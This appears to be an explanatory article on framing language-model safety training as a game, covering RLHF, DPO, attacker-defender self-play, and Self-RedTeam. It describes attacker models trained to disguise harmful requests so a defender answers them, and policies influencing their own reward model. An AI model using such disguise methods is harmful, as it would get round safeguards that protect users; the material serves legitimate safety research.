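# Safety training of language models as a non-cooperative game, and how it differs from standard RLHF

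## What does standard RLHF optimise, and what makes training a game?

Developers use safety training to teach a language model to refuse harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. A standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the first model by rewarding it for answers the second model scores highly. Since 2023, and mostly in 2025 and 2026, researchers have recast this procedure as a non-cooperative game, in which each player maximises its own payoff and the players cannot make binding agreements. In some versions, one model writes prompts meant to cause failures and another has to answer them safely. In others, two models compete to give the answer people would prefer.

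A training method described as a game may differ from standard RLHF in substance or only in vocabulary. Telling which requires knowing what standard RLHF optimises.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Much later work builds on a method from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, into the assistant InstructGPT in three steps. First, they hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Second, the contractors ranked four to nine model answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the pairwise comparisons in these rankings (36 for a ranking of nine answers) to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Third, the language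 model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise the score. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many.

The step from comparisons to scores needs an assumption about how people choose. Write x for the prompt, y and y′ for two answers to it, and r(x,y) for the score of an answer. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, makes the chance of preferring one answer depend only on the difference between the two scores:

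P(y over y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. To fit the reward model, developers adjust r to make the choices people made as probable as possible. They do this by minimising −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the pairs, where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one.

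Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so a reward of 4 has meaning only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. Because every answer gets one number, the scores always put the answers in a single order, which rules out circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). Policy-against-policy games were developed largely to avoid this restriction.

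The fitted scores are also rough. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors whose comparisons were in the training data, and 69.6% of choices by other contractors. Those rates are respectable, since the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, but the models still mispredicted more than a quarter of choices.

### The objective, and the same objective without a reward model

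A policy is a language model seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability, given the input; π(y|x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with y. Standard RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The prompts x come from a fixed collection D, the answers y come from π itself, and π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the one that the imitation step produced. The second term is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. In effect, it penalises each answer for having become more likely than it was under π_ref. An answer that training has made ten times as likely receives a penalty of about 2.3β. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model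 is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. A line of algebra turns the objective for that prompt into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The policy has no influence on the first part, and the second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the optimum. The best policy is simply the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

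Suppose the reference model has only two answers to a harmful request. It complies with probability 0.8 and refuses with probability 0.2, and the reward model scores the refusal two points higher. The optimal policy refuses 65% of the time with β = 1 and 93% with β = 0.5. For any positive β and finite rewards, it still has a nonzero probability of complying.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, runs the same algebra backwards. Solving the formula for r gives

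r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is nearly impossible to compute for a language model, because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels:

P(y over y′) = σ( β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π*(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)) )

The right-hand side no longer contains the reward, so developers can replace π* with the policy they are training and fit it directly to the recorded comparisons, using the same kind of loss they would have used for a reward model. They don't need a separate reward model or newly generated answers during training.

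DPO and RLHF share an objective, provided that the Bradley-Terry assumption holds and the preference comparisons cover the answers that matter. In practice their results differ somewhat. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer, which may shift probability towards answers that appear nowhere in the data. In several comparisons of the two methods, DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning for this or related reasons. The difference hardly matters for whether training is a game, because both methods take the same things as given.

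### What standard training holds fixed

The prompts are one of these. Ouyang and colleagues describe a training environment that presents a random customer prompt, takes a response, returns a reward and ends the episode. The model's response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. The objective is therefore an average over D, and if D contains no requests of a certain kind, the model's handling of them doesn't affect the objective, however bad it is. How the model responds to such requests depends on how its training generalises.

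A model trained with RLHF can generalise beyond the prompts it was trained on. InstructGPT, for example, could follow some instructions in non-English languages and about computer code, although such prompts were rare in its training data. Safety is harder because some users deliberately search for prompts that the training did not cover. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that standard safety training on a fixed preference dataset leaves a model vulnerable to attacks missing from that dataset.

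The judge, meaning the model that scores or compares outputs during training, also stays fixed. Once the reward model has been trained, the policy is optimised against it, including its mistakes, which can be systematic. When Ouyang and colleagues collected training data, they prioritised helpfulness to the user, even when a request was potentially harmful. They asked contractors to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. A policy can score very well with a judge trained on such data without being especially safe.

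And there is no opponent. The objective contains one policy and one payoff, and nobody else gains or loses by what the policy does.

In practice, the reward model, the answers and the prompts can all change during training. Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers can repeat the last two steps, collecting new comparisons on the current best policy and training a new reward model on them, though most of their own comparisons came from the earlier, imitation-trained models. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) present the generic algorithm as alternating between learning the reward and training the policy, which means the policy's environment changes as it learns. By 2026, according to Lambert, leading models go through many rounds of training. Online variants of DPO generate new answers from the current model instead of relying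 on old ones. The prompts also change in a common procedure that Paulus and colleagues describe, in which developers train an attacker model to write adversarial prompts, train the main model to resist them, and repeat the process.

The difference between RLHF and a game is therefore one of degree, but a usable dividing line is that a changing environment becomes a player only when whatever supplies the prompts or verdicts has its own payoff and adapts to raise it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph on the overlap between game theory and reinforcement learning, states that treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct as long as their behaviour stays fixed, but fails when they are learning too. If developers freeze an attacker and train only the defender, the defender faces an ordinary RLHF problem with an unusual set of prompts,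 which is no longer the case if both keep learning.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on the strategies they all choose.

An assistant receives a prompt that could be a disguised harmful request or a harmless one that looks suspicious, and it cannot tell which. The user, as attacker, decides which kind to send, and the assistant, as defender, decides whether to answer. Each cell of the table lists the attacker's payoff first.

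| | Defender answers | Defender refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker sends a harmful request | 3, −3 | −1, 1 |
| Attacker sends a benign request | 2, 1 | 0, −1 |

The attacker most wants an answer to the harmful request but also has some use for an answer to the benign one. The defender loses a lot by answering a harmful request and a little by refusing a benign one.

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest reward, given what the others do. If the attacker always sends harmful requests, the defender's best response is to refuse. If the defender always refuses, the attacker does better with benign requests (0 instead of −1). The defender should then answer, and the attacker should go back to harmful requests, so in every cell one player does better by switching.

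The game does settle if the players can randomise. If the defender refuses half the time, the attacker earns 1 on average from either kind of request and has no reason to favour one. If the attacker sends harmful requests a third of the time, the defender earns −1/3 on average whether it answers or refuses. Neither player can then gain by changing only its own strategy, which is what makes a set of strategies a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium is stable, but its outcome isn't necessarily good for anyone. Here the defender still answers half of the harmful requests it gets.

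Both players would do better in the bottom-left cell, where the attacker sends benign requests and the defender answers them. Their payoffs there are 2 and 1, compared with 1 and −1/3 at equilibrium. But an agreement to play this way would not hold, because the attacker could earn 3 by switching to harmful requests while the defender still answered everything. "Non-cooperative" means only that no outside authority enforces such agreements, so each player has to look after its own payoff. The players' interests may still overlap.

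A zero-sum game is the special case in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Games without that restriction are called general-sum. The example becomes zero-sum if we replace each of the attacker's payoffs with the negative of the defender's, so that the attacker now earns 1 when the defender refuses a benign request and loses 1 when the defender answers it. The defender's payoffs stay the same, but at the new equilibrium it refuses two thirds of the time instead of half, because its refusal rate has to leave the attacker indifferent between its options and the attacker's payoffs have changed. In attacker-defender training, the choice of the attacker's reward can likewise change the trained defender, even if the defender's own reward is unchanged.

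### Who moves first

So far both players have chosen without seeing the other's choice. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits first and a follower responds to that commitment. If the defender leads in the original, general-sum example by publishing a refusal rate slightly above one half, the attacker's best response is to send benign requests, and the defender's payoff rises from −1/3 to almost 0. In the zero-sum version, committing first doesn't help the defender, because the best rate to announce is still two thirds and the payoff stays at −1/3.

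The outcome also depends on what the follower sees. In the standard Stackelberg setting, the follower knows the leader's strategy, such as a refusal rate, but not the leader's actual move. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the follower sees the move itself, which is the leader's finished answer, so the leader gains nothing by randomising. The same is true in the table if the attacker moves first and the defender can see whether the request is harmful. The defender refuses harmful requests and answers benign ones, and the attacker, knowing this, sends a benign one.

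A real language model sits somewhere in between, since it reads the whole prompt before answering but has to guess the intent behind it. Its strategy is a policy that specifies a response to every prompt it might receive. A Nash equilibrium requires those responses to be optimal only for prompts the attacker actually sends. A subgame-perfect equilibrium requires them to be optimal for every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. This stronger requirement is a large part of what matters for a safety claim about unseen inputs.

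### Three kinds of game in the literature

*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field and classifies games partly by who the players are and partly by whether they move simultaneously or in turn. For safety training, it is simpler to classify each game by what it allows to change that RLHF holds fixed.

Games between an attacker and a defender let the prompts change during training. The attacker is a language model that writes prompts, and the defender answers them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses a single reward, which the defender maximises and the attacker minimises, so the game is zero-sum. Paulus and colleagues give each player its own reward and its own KL penalty, and their game is zero-sum only if the attacker's reward is the exact negative of the defender's.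 Both games are non-cooperative. Attacker-defender games are also the kind that comes closest to training for the worst case instead of the average one.

When two policies play each other, the prompts still come from a fixed collection, but the payoff of an answer depends on what the opponent answers. Both policies respond to the same prompt, and each earns the probability that a preference model, which compares two answers instead of scoring one, favours its response. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, give a compact statement of the best-known version, Nash learning from human feedback, which dates from 2023. Player 1's payoff is

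E[ P(y₁ over y₂) ] − β · KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref)

and player 2's is the same with the roles exchanged. The two preference probabilities always add up to one and the KL terms cancel, which makes the game constant-sum. Subtracting one half from each payoff turns it into a zero-sum game without altering anyone's best response. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* belongs here too, as the version in which the policies take turns. Nobody in these games is trying to provoke a harmful answer, so whatever they contribute to safety has to come through the preferences.

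The remaining kind of game is between a policy and its evaluator, which also changes during training. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) applies this view to RLHF where developers keep retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers. If they train the reward model almost to convergence between policy updates, the process approximates a Stackelberg game. The policy is the leader because its answers determine the data, and the reward model is the follower because it fits that data as closely as it can. Their objectives differ but are not directly opposed, since the policy is trained to maximise reward and the reward model to minimise its own prediction error. A policy update that accounts for the reward model's response can therefore raise future scores by influencing what the reward model learns next.

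## How does the objective change when an adversary chooses the prompts?

The standard RLHF objective, for comparison, is

max over π: E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with x drawn from D and y from π(y|x)

In an attacker-defender game, a second model takes the place of D. Training draws a seed prompt s, which is a plain harmful or benign request. The attacker ρ(x|s) rewrites it as the prompt x, and the defender π(y|x) answers x without seeing s. In the zero-sum form, both players act on one expected reward:

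min over ρ, max over π: E[ r(x,y) ], with x drawn from ρ(x|s) and y from π(y|x)

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* uses essentially this objective, with additions that make it trainable.

Against any given defender, an attacker with no other constraint does best by always choosing the rewriting that earns the defender the lowest reward. The objective therefore replaces the average reward over phrasings of each seed with the reward on the worst phrasing, but it still averages over the seeds, which developers supply. If the seeds leave out a harmful topic, an attacker that stays faithful to them will leave it out too.

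An attacker that settles on a single prompt is also of little use for training. In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024) have the attacker produce x directly, without a seed, and give it a bonus reward for prompts that differ from its earlier ones in wording and meaning. In a simplified version of their game, they find that without a term of this kind the attacker converges to one prompt. They also point out that little changes for the defender. Its training step is the same as in RLHF, except that the prompts come from the latest attacker and the KL penalty measures distance from the defender's own previous version instead of from a permanently frozen model.

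The zero-sum form also needs a reward that can be compared across prompts. A Bradley-Terry reward model determines scores only up to an arbitrary constant for each prompt. This doesn't matter in RLHF, because the policy never chooses between prompts. When an attacker chooses the prompts, differences between these constants could steer it toward ones the defender already handles well. Zheng and colleagues therefore use a classifier's probability that an answer is safe, which has the same meaning for every prompt.

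The general-sum form, which Paulus and colleagues use in their method AdvGame, has two objectives:

attacker: max over ρ of E[ r_A(s,x,y) ] − β · KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ref)

defender: max over π of E[ r_D(s,x,y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Both expectations are taken over the same seeds, prompts and answers. The rewards r_A and r_D take the seed and its harmful or benign label as inputs, because the judge's verdict depends on what the attacker was asked to disguise. A solution is a Nash equilibrium of the two problems together.

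The attacker's KL penalty keeps its prompts close to text that a reference model would write. Paulus and colleagues include it partly to keep the search within readable language, and they accept that the defender then trains only against readable attacks. The penalty also softens the worst case. By the same algebra as for the RLHF optimum, the attacker's best response is

ρ*(x|s) = ρ_ref(x|s) · exp( E[r_A(s,x,y)]/β ) / Z(s)

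where the expectation is over the defender's answers to x. With β = 0.1, the value in their experiments, a rewriting that earns the attacker 0.1 more than another gains a factor of about 2.7 in relative probability, and one that earns 1 more gains a factor of about 22,000. A very small β gives an attacker that searches for the single worst prompt. A very large one gives an attacker that hardly moves from ρ_ref, and the defender is then back to RLHF on a fixed source of prompts. Average-case and worst-case training are the two ends of this scale, and actual attackers are somewhere between them.

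### What each objective costs

In an invented example, a defender divides a fixed amount of effort between two styles of attack, A and B. It spends a share b on A and 1 − b on B, and effort against one style doesn't help against the other. It fails on A at rate 1 − b and on B at rate b. In the training data, 95% of attacks use style A.

| Effort on A (b) | Failure on A | Failure on B | Average failure on the data | Worst-case failure |
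|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 90% | 14% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The average failure rate is 0.95(1 − b) + 0.05b, which falls as b rises, so the average-case optimum is b = 1. That defender fails on only 5% of the attacks in its data, but it has no protection against B. The worst-case optimum is b = 0.5, which gives a failure rate of 50% whatever the attacker does, ten times the average-case defender's rate on the original mix.

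Which defender is better depends on what attackers do after release. The b = 1 defender fails exactly as often as attackers use B, so it remains the better choice until B makes up half of all attacks. The original 5% may be a fair forecast if attackers can't tell which style works or are slow to share what they learn. But if they can try both and share the results, B's share will grow because B works, and the 5% will be out of date. The case for worst-case training rests on the prediction that attackers will adapt, which is a good one for public chatbots but gives little indication of how far or how fast they will do so.

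Repeatedly training against the latest attack also won't find the worst-case defender. The attacker would switch to B, the defender would train against B, and the two would cycle like the players in the previous section's table. At the equilibrium, the attacker uses each style half the time, and the defender has no reason to move from b = 0.5.

Averages can mislead in testing as well as in training. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) is a benchmark that changes the apparent intent of a request while keeping the underlying task the same. It found that some models looked safe on average over prompts but behaved inconsistently across matched versions of one task.

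The average and worst-case objectives conflict in this example only because the defender has a fixed amount of effort to divide between resisting A and resisting B. If learning to resist B took nothing away from resisting A, the defender could bring both failure rates to zero, and that policy would be optimal under both objectives.

### When the attacker makes no difference

Paulus and colleagues make a more general version of this point about their own game. The defender's problem, they observe, separates prompt by prompt and doesn't depend on the attacker. To see why, suppose for now that the defender's reward depends only on the prompt and the answer. Write w(x) for how often the attacker produces x, and group the defender's objective by prompt:

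Σ_x w(x) · [ E_{y∼π(y|x)} r_D(x,y) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ]

The defender's behaviour on x appears only in the bracket for x. If the defender can choose its behaviour on each prompt separately, it maximises the sum by maximising every bracket, and the weight in front of a bracket does not change where its maximum lies. The solution is therefore the RLHF optimum from the previous section, with r_D as the reward, and it does not depend on the attacker. The game changes only which prompts receive training, so with unlimited capacity, training on every prompt, and the same reward and reference model, it produces the same policy as RLHF.

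This result implies that equilibrium doesn't add a new kind of safety, but the attacker is still useful because no real training run covers every prompt. Where w(x) is zero, the defender's response to x doesn't affect the objective. In principle, the attacker's KL penalty keeps w(x) positive for every rewriting that ρ_ref could produce, but a rewriting with a probability of one in a billion never turns up in practice. AdvGame uses batches of 32 seeds, two rewritings of each and at most 1,000 steps, so its defender trains on at most about 64,000 attack prompts, and it may matter a great deal how well the attacker chooses them.

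*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) defines its solution as a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to respond optimally to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. The training procedure, however, improves the defender only on prompts sampled from a frozen attacker, then freezes the defender and trains the attacker. The defender's behaviour on other prompts comes from generalisation, as it does in RLHF.

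The assumption of unlimited capacity fails too. Separation requires a policy that works like a lookup table, with an independent entry for each prompt. A language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update that improves one answer may worsen another. The weights w(x) then determine which errors remain, as in the example with A and B. Shared parameters are also why developers hope the defender will resist attacks it has never seen.

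### When the defender cannot see the intent

A third assumption is that the defender sees the seed s and the label c that marks it as harmful or benign. This would be false even for a defender with unlimited capacity and complete coverage. In AdvGame the defender's reward depends on s as well as on x, so the paper writes the solution as π*(y|c,s,x). A defender with that policy would know what the user really wanted. The trained defender sees only x and, as Paulus and colleagues note in their derivation, has to infer the rest. Their argument for a unique equilibrium also treats c and s as known, so strictly it applies to a defender that sees them.

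For a defender that sees only x, the reward that counts is an average over the seeds that might lie behind x:

r̄(x,y) = Σ_s P(s|x) · r_D(s,x,y), where P(s|x) is proportional to P(s) · ρ(x|s)

The problem can still be solved separately for each prompt. But the reward now depends on ρ, so the best answer to x depends on how the attacker behaves.

In another invented example, half of the seeds are harmful and half benign, and the attacker turns 60% of the benign ones into the same ambiguous prompt x. The defender earns +1 for answering a benign request or refusing a harmful one, and −1 otherwise.

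| Harmful seeds that become x | Share of x that is harmful | Expected reward for answering | Expected reward for refusing | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 25% | +0.50 | −0.50 | Answer |
| 80% | 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57% | −0.14 | +0.14 | Refuse |

The text of x, the reward and the defender's abilities are the same in both rows. Only the attacker's behavior differs, and this reverses the defender's best response. The KL penalty makes the change less abrupt, but it is still large. If the reference model answers x half the time and β = 0.1, the optimal defender answers almost always in the first row and about 5% of the time in the second.

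No amount of RLHF on a fixed set of prompts could find both of these responses, because a fixed set contains one particular mixture of intents behind x. The two objectives therefore differ even with unlimited capacity and full coverage. The difference is limited by how many prompts are truly ambiguous, since that determines how much an attacker can shift the defender's beliefs. If the attacker could turn every seed into x, half of the requests behind x would be harmful, and the defender would earn zero on average whatever it did. But most harmful requests can't be disguised that well without becoming different requests.

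The mixture of seeds matters as much as the attacker. Wen and colleagues train on equal numbers of harmful and benign seeds, as in the example. Suppose that only 10% of real requests are harmful, and that users disguise them at the rate in the second row. Then about 13% of the people who send x have a harmful purpose, and the defender should answer. A defender that learned to refuse x in training would refuse mostly innocent users, even though it had played the training game perfectly. If training used no benign seeds, every prompt would come from a harmful seed, and the defender should refuse everything. For this reason, *Chasing Moving Targets* has the attacker rewrite benign seeds as well.

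A suitable reward can remove the dependence on the attacker. In *Chasing Moving Targets*, the reward for refusing or complying depends on whether a classifier labels the visible prompt harmful, regardless of the seed. The reward is then a function of x and y alone, so the separation argument applies again. However, the classifier has to give each ambiguous prompt one fixed label, harmful or not. Wen and colleagues instead judge refusals by the seed, so their defender has to learn how often each kind of user sends x.

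These calculations assume that the defender knows, or can learn from training, how common each intent is. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study a stricter case, in which the defender has no such frequencies and must be safe against every malicious intent. They consider a prompt that is useful to answer in one conversation and harmful to answer in another, and a defender that sees only the current prompt. They prove that this defender cannot guarantee zero harm and still be of any use in the benign conversation, because any chance of answering is a chance of causing harm, so it must always refuse. In the example, it would have to refuse x even if only one sender in a million meant harm. Earlier messages help when they reveal which conversation it is, but they also prove that no fixed number of recent prompts is enough in general.

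In both the example and the theorem, the model either answers or refuses. OpenAI has moved away from that choice in training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests for the same technical information about igniting pyrotechnics. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutrally worded one and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced the reward for correct refusal with the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for the answer's safety and one for its helpfulness. An answer that stays general, or a refusal that offers alternatives, can score well on both. In a controlled comparison on prompts from ChatGPT users, this training made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones.

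Allowing the defender to give a partial answer also weakens the attacker. If a partial answer in the example earns +0.4 whether the sender is harmless or not, it is the best choice when between 30% and 70% of the requests behind x are harmful. Within that range, the attacker gains nothing by changing the proportion. The defender still has to guess the intent, but a wrong guess lowers its reward by less.

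*Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2025) applies similar reasoning after training. Its system generates several candidate replies to a prompt, including a safe default, and scores each for helpfulness and risk. Because the system cannot observe the user's intent, it must use the same probabilities over the replies for well-meaning and hostile users. It picks the probabilities that maximize expected helpfulness while keeping expected risk within a fixed margin of the default's. This limit applies to each prompt separately, so safe replies to other prompts cannot offset a dangerous reply to this one.

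### An opponent that only sets a price

So far, the penalty for answering a harmful request has equaled the penalty for refusing a harmless one. If the penalty for answering a harmful request were 5 instead of 1, the defender would be indifferent between answering and refusing when 25% of the requests behind x were harmful, instead of 50%. Developers can set this penalty by hand or have it learned during training. Methods that learn it also have a min-max objective, so they are easy to mistake for attacker-defender games.

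Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, collect separate human judgements of helpfulness and harm. They fit a reward model R to the first and a cost model C to the second, with positive costs for harmful answers. Ideally, they write, the policy would maximise R while keeping C at or below zero for every prompt and every answer. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they replace it with a limit on the average cost. The resulting problem is

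min over π, max over λ ≥ 0: −E[ R(x,y) ] + λ · ( E[ C(x,y) ] + d )

where d sets how strict the limit is. The multiplier λ is the price of harm. It rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls when the cost is under it.

Formally, λ is an opponent because it has a payoff and is adjusted to increase it. But its strategy is a single number that applies equally to all prompts, and the prompts still come from D. It can raise the penalty for harm, but it cannot select the prompts that cause it. In the example with styles A and B, suppose developers allow an average failure rate of 10%. The defender that ignores B fails on 5% of the data, which is within the limit. The multiplier therefore falls to zero, and nothing in the objective trains the defender to fail less on B.

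*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) argues that limiting the average cost is often inadequate when rare, severe harms matter most. It instead constrains the whole distribution of costs relative to the reference model's. This catches bad outcomes that an average would hide, but only if prompts in D produce them.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, keep constraints on averages but allow several at once, each with its own multiplier. For fixed multipliers, the inner problem is ordinary RLHF with a weighted sum of rewards, and the best policy is again the reference model reweighted by an exponential of that sum. Updating the policy and the multipliers together is harder, because the updates can be unstable, as in a game, even without an adversary. In a simple min-max problem they give, simultaneous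 updates spiral away from the solution, although the average of all the versions along the way approaches it. This matters because developers release the last version, not the average. Their remedy is to update each side using a prediction of the other's next update. They prove that the last version then converges to the optimum if the policy can take any form, and to somewhere near it if the policy has a limited set of parameters.

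The adversaries in Safe RLHF were people. Before the second and third of its three training rounds, researchers attacked the current model by hand and added prompts that exposed weaknesses the original data had not covered. The prompt set stayed fixed during each round of reinforcement learning.

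## How is a zero-sum game between attacker and defender trained?

### Earlier attackers and defenders

Attacker-defender games grew out of a slower routine in which people searched for prompts that made a finished model misbehave, developers trained the model on those prompts, and the search began again on the new version. The manual attacks between rounds of Safe RLHF followed this pattern. Each round's attacks target a model that the next round replaces, so the defender's training is always one round behind.

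In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the search for attacks. They used Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, both as the chatbot under attack and as the attacker that wrote questions for it. A smaller model estimated the probability that each reply was offensive. The researchers trained the attacker by reinforcement learning to raise that probability, with a KL penalty to keep its questions varied. They did not update the chatbot, so this was not yet a game.

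Before training, 3.7% of the attacker's questions drew offensive replies. Training with the weakest KL penalty tested raised this to more than 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible". The attacker had mostly settled on asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, which worked well. Because a frozen chatbot never learns to handle that question, an attacker rewarded only for success has little reason to look for others.

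Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, train the defender as well as the attacker. The two play over a conversation of several turns, and a toxicity model scores each of the defender's replies. When a reply is toxic, the attacker gains points and the defender loses the same number. A non-toxic reply has the opposite effect, and a neutral one leaves both scores unchanged. Each player's points are added up over the conversation, so the whole game is zero-sum.

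Ma and colleagues keep a population of attackers and a population of defenders, rather than one of each. Both populations start with a single model. In every iteration, they train a new attacker against a random mixture of the existing defenders, and a new defender against a mixture of the attackers. The new attacker gets a bonus for attacks unlike those of the other attackers. They then enter every attacker's results against every defender in a payoff table and compute the table's equilibrium, which assigns each model a probability. These probabilities determine the mixtures for the next iteration.

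Populations help with the cycling between attack styles A and B in the previous section, because a defender that trains against a mixture of old and new attackers loses reward if it forgets how to resist A while learning to resist B. However, the solution is a mixture of models, so developers who wanted to deploy it would have to keep several defenders and pick one at random for each conversation. The table also grows quickly. Adding one model to each side of a ten-by-ten table requires 21 new match-ups.

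Zheng and colleagues, whose 2024 method appeared at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2025, return to one attacker and one defender, each a separate model. In each round, each model trains only against the other's version from the previous round. They rely on the attacker's bonus for variety to discourage repetition. In their safety experiments, they reward the defender only for safe answers, so nothing but the KL penalty discourages it from refusing every request.

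### One training step of Self-RedTeam

In Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both attacker and defender in a zero-sum game, and its instructions specify which role to play. Mickel Liu, Liwei Jiang and colleagues released the method in June 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their paper is titled *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*.

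The seeds come from WildJailbreak, a public dataset of harmful and benign requests. One harmful seed asks for a program that deletes government files, and a benign counterpart asks for one that reads public government files. A training step then runs as follows:

1. The training program freezes a copy of the current model to play the games and draws a batch of seeds, half of them harmful and half benign.
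2. For half the seeds of each kind, the model receives the attacker's instructions and a seed s. It writes some private reasoning and then a rewritten prompt x, which should mislead the defender but keep the seed's intent. The remaining seeds go to the defender unchanged.
3. The same model receives x with the defender's instructions. It sees neither the attacker's reasoning nor, if the attacker has rewritten it, the original seed. It writes private reasoning of its own and then an answer y.
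4. WildGuard, a safety classifier with seven billion parameters, supplies three yes-or-no labels: whether x is harmful, whether y is harmful, and whether y is a refusal.
5. A fixed formula converts the labels into a reward for each role.
6. The learning algorithm compares each reward with the average for that role and adjusts the model, which plays both roles again in the next step.

Private reasoning lets the attacker plan how to disguise a request without revealing the plan to the defender. The classifier doesn't judge this reasoning either, so only the prompt and the answer count as moves in the game. Liu and colleagues stopped training after 200 steps. Each experiment took an average of two to four hours on four high-end graphics processors.

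### What each player earns

The defender's reward for the outcome of a game has two parts. Write h for the size of the harm reward and f for the size of the refusal reward:

harm reward: +h if y is harmless, −h if y is harmful

refusal reward: +f if the defender refuses a harmful prompt or answers a benign one, −f if it answers a harmful prompt or refuses a benign one

The attacker receives the negative of both. If h and f are both 1, the four main cases work out like this:

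| Prompt | Defender's response | Harm reward | Refusal reward | Defender's total | Attacker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Benign | Gives a harmless answer | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Benign | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A defender can also answer a harmful prompt harmlessly instead of refusing, for instance by giving general safety advice. It earns 1 for the harmless answer and loses 1 for not refusing, for a total of 0, whereas a refusal would have earned 2. The reward therefore favours refusal even where a partial answer would be safe, unlike the reward OpenAI used for GPT-5, which multiplies safety by helpfulness.

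Preventing over-refusal takes both benign seeds and the refusal reward. Without benign seeds, refusing everything would be the best policy. With equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, refusing everything earns 1 on average, answering everything earns 0, and refusing only the harmful ones earns 2. But if the harm reward were the only one, refusing a benign prompt would earn as much as answering it.

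The sizes of the two rewards determine how cautious the defender should be when it is unsure. Suppose it thinks a prompt has probability p of being harmful, and that it would give a harmful answer if so. Answering and refusing then have the same expected reward when

p = f / (h + 2f)

With equal rewards, the defender should refuse when p is above one third. Doubling h lowers this threshold to one quarter.

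The attacker also needs to rewrite some of the benign seeds, because if only harmful prompts were elaborate, the defender could learn to refuse anything elaborate. In the Self-RedTeam mix, plain harmful, rewritten harmful, plain benign and rewritten benign prompts each make up a quarter. As long as the attacker keeps the intent of its seeds, a rewritten prompt is therefore as likely to be harmful as a plain one.

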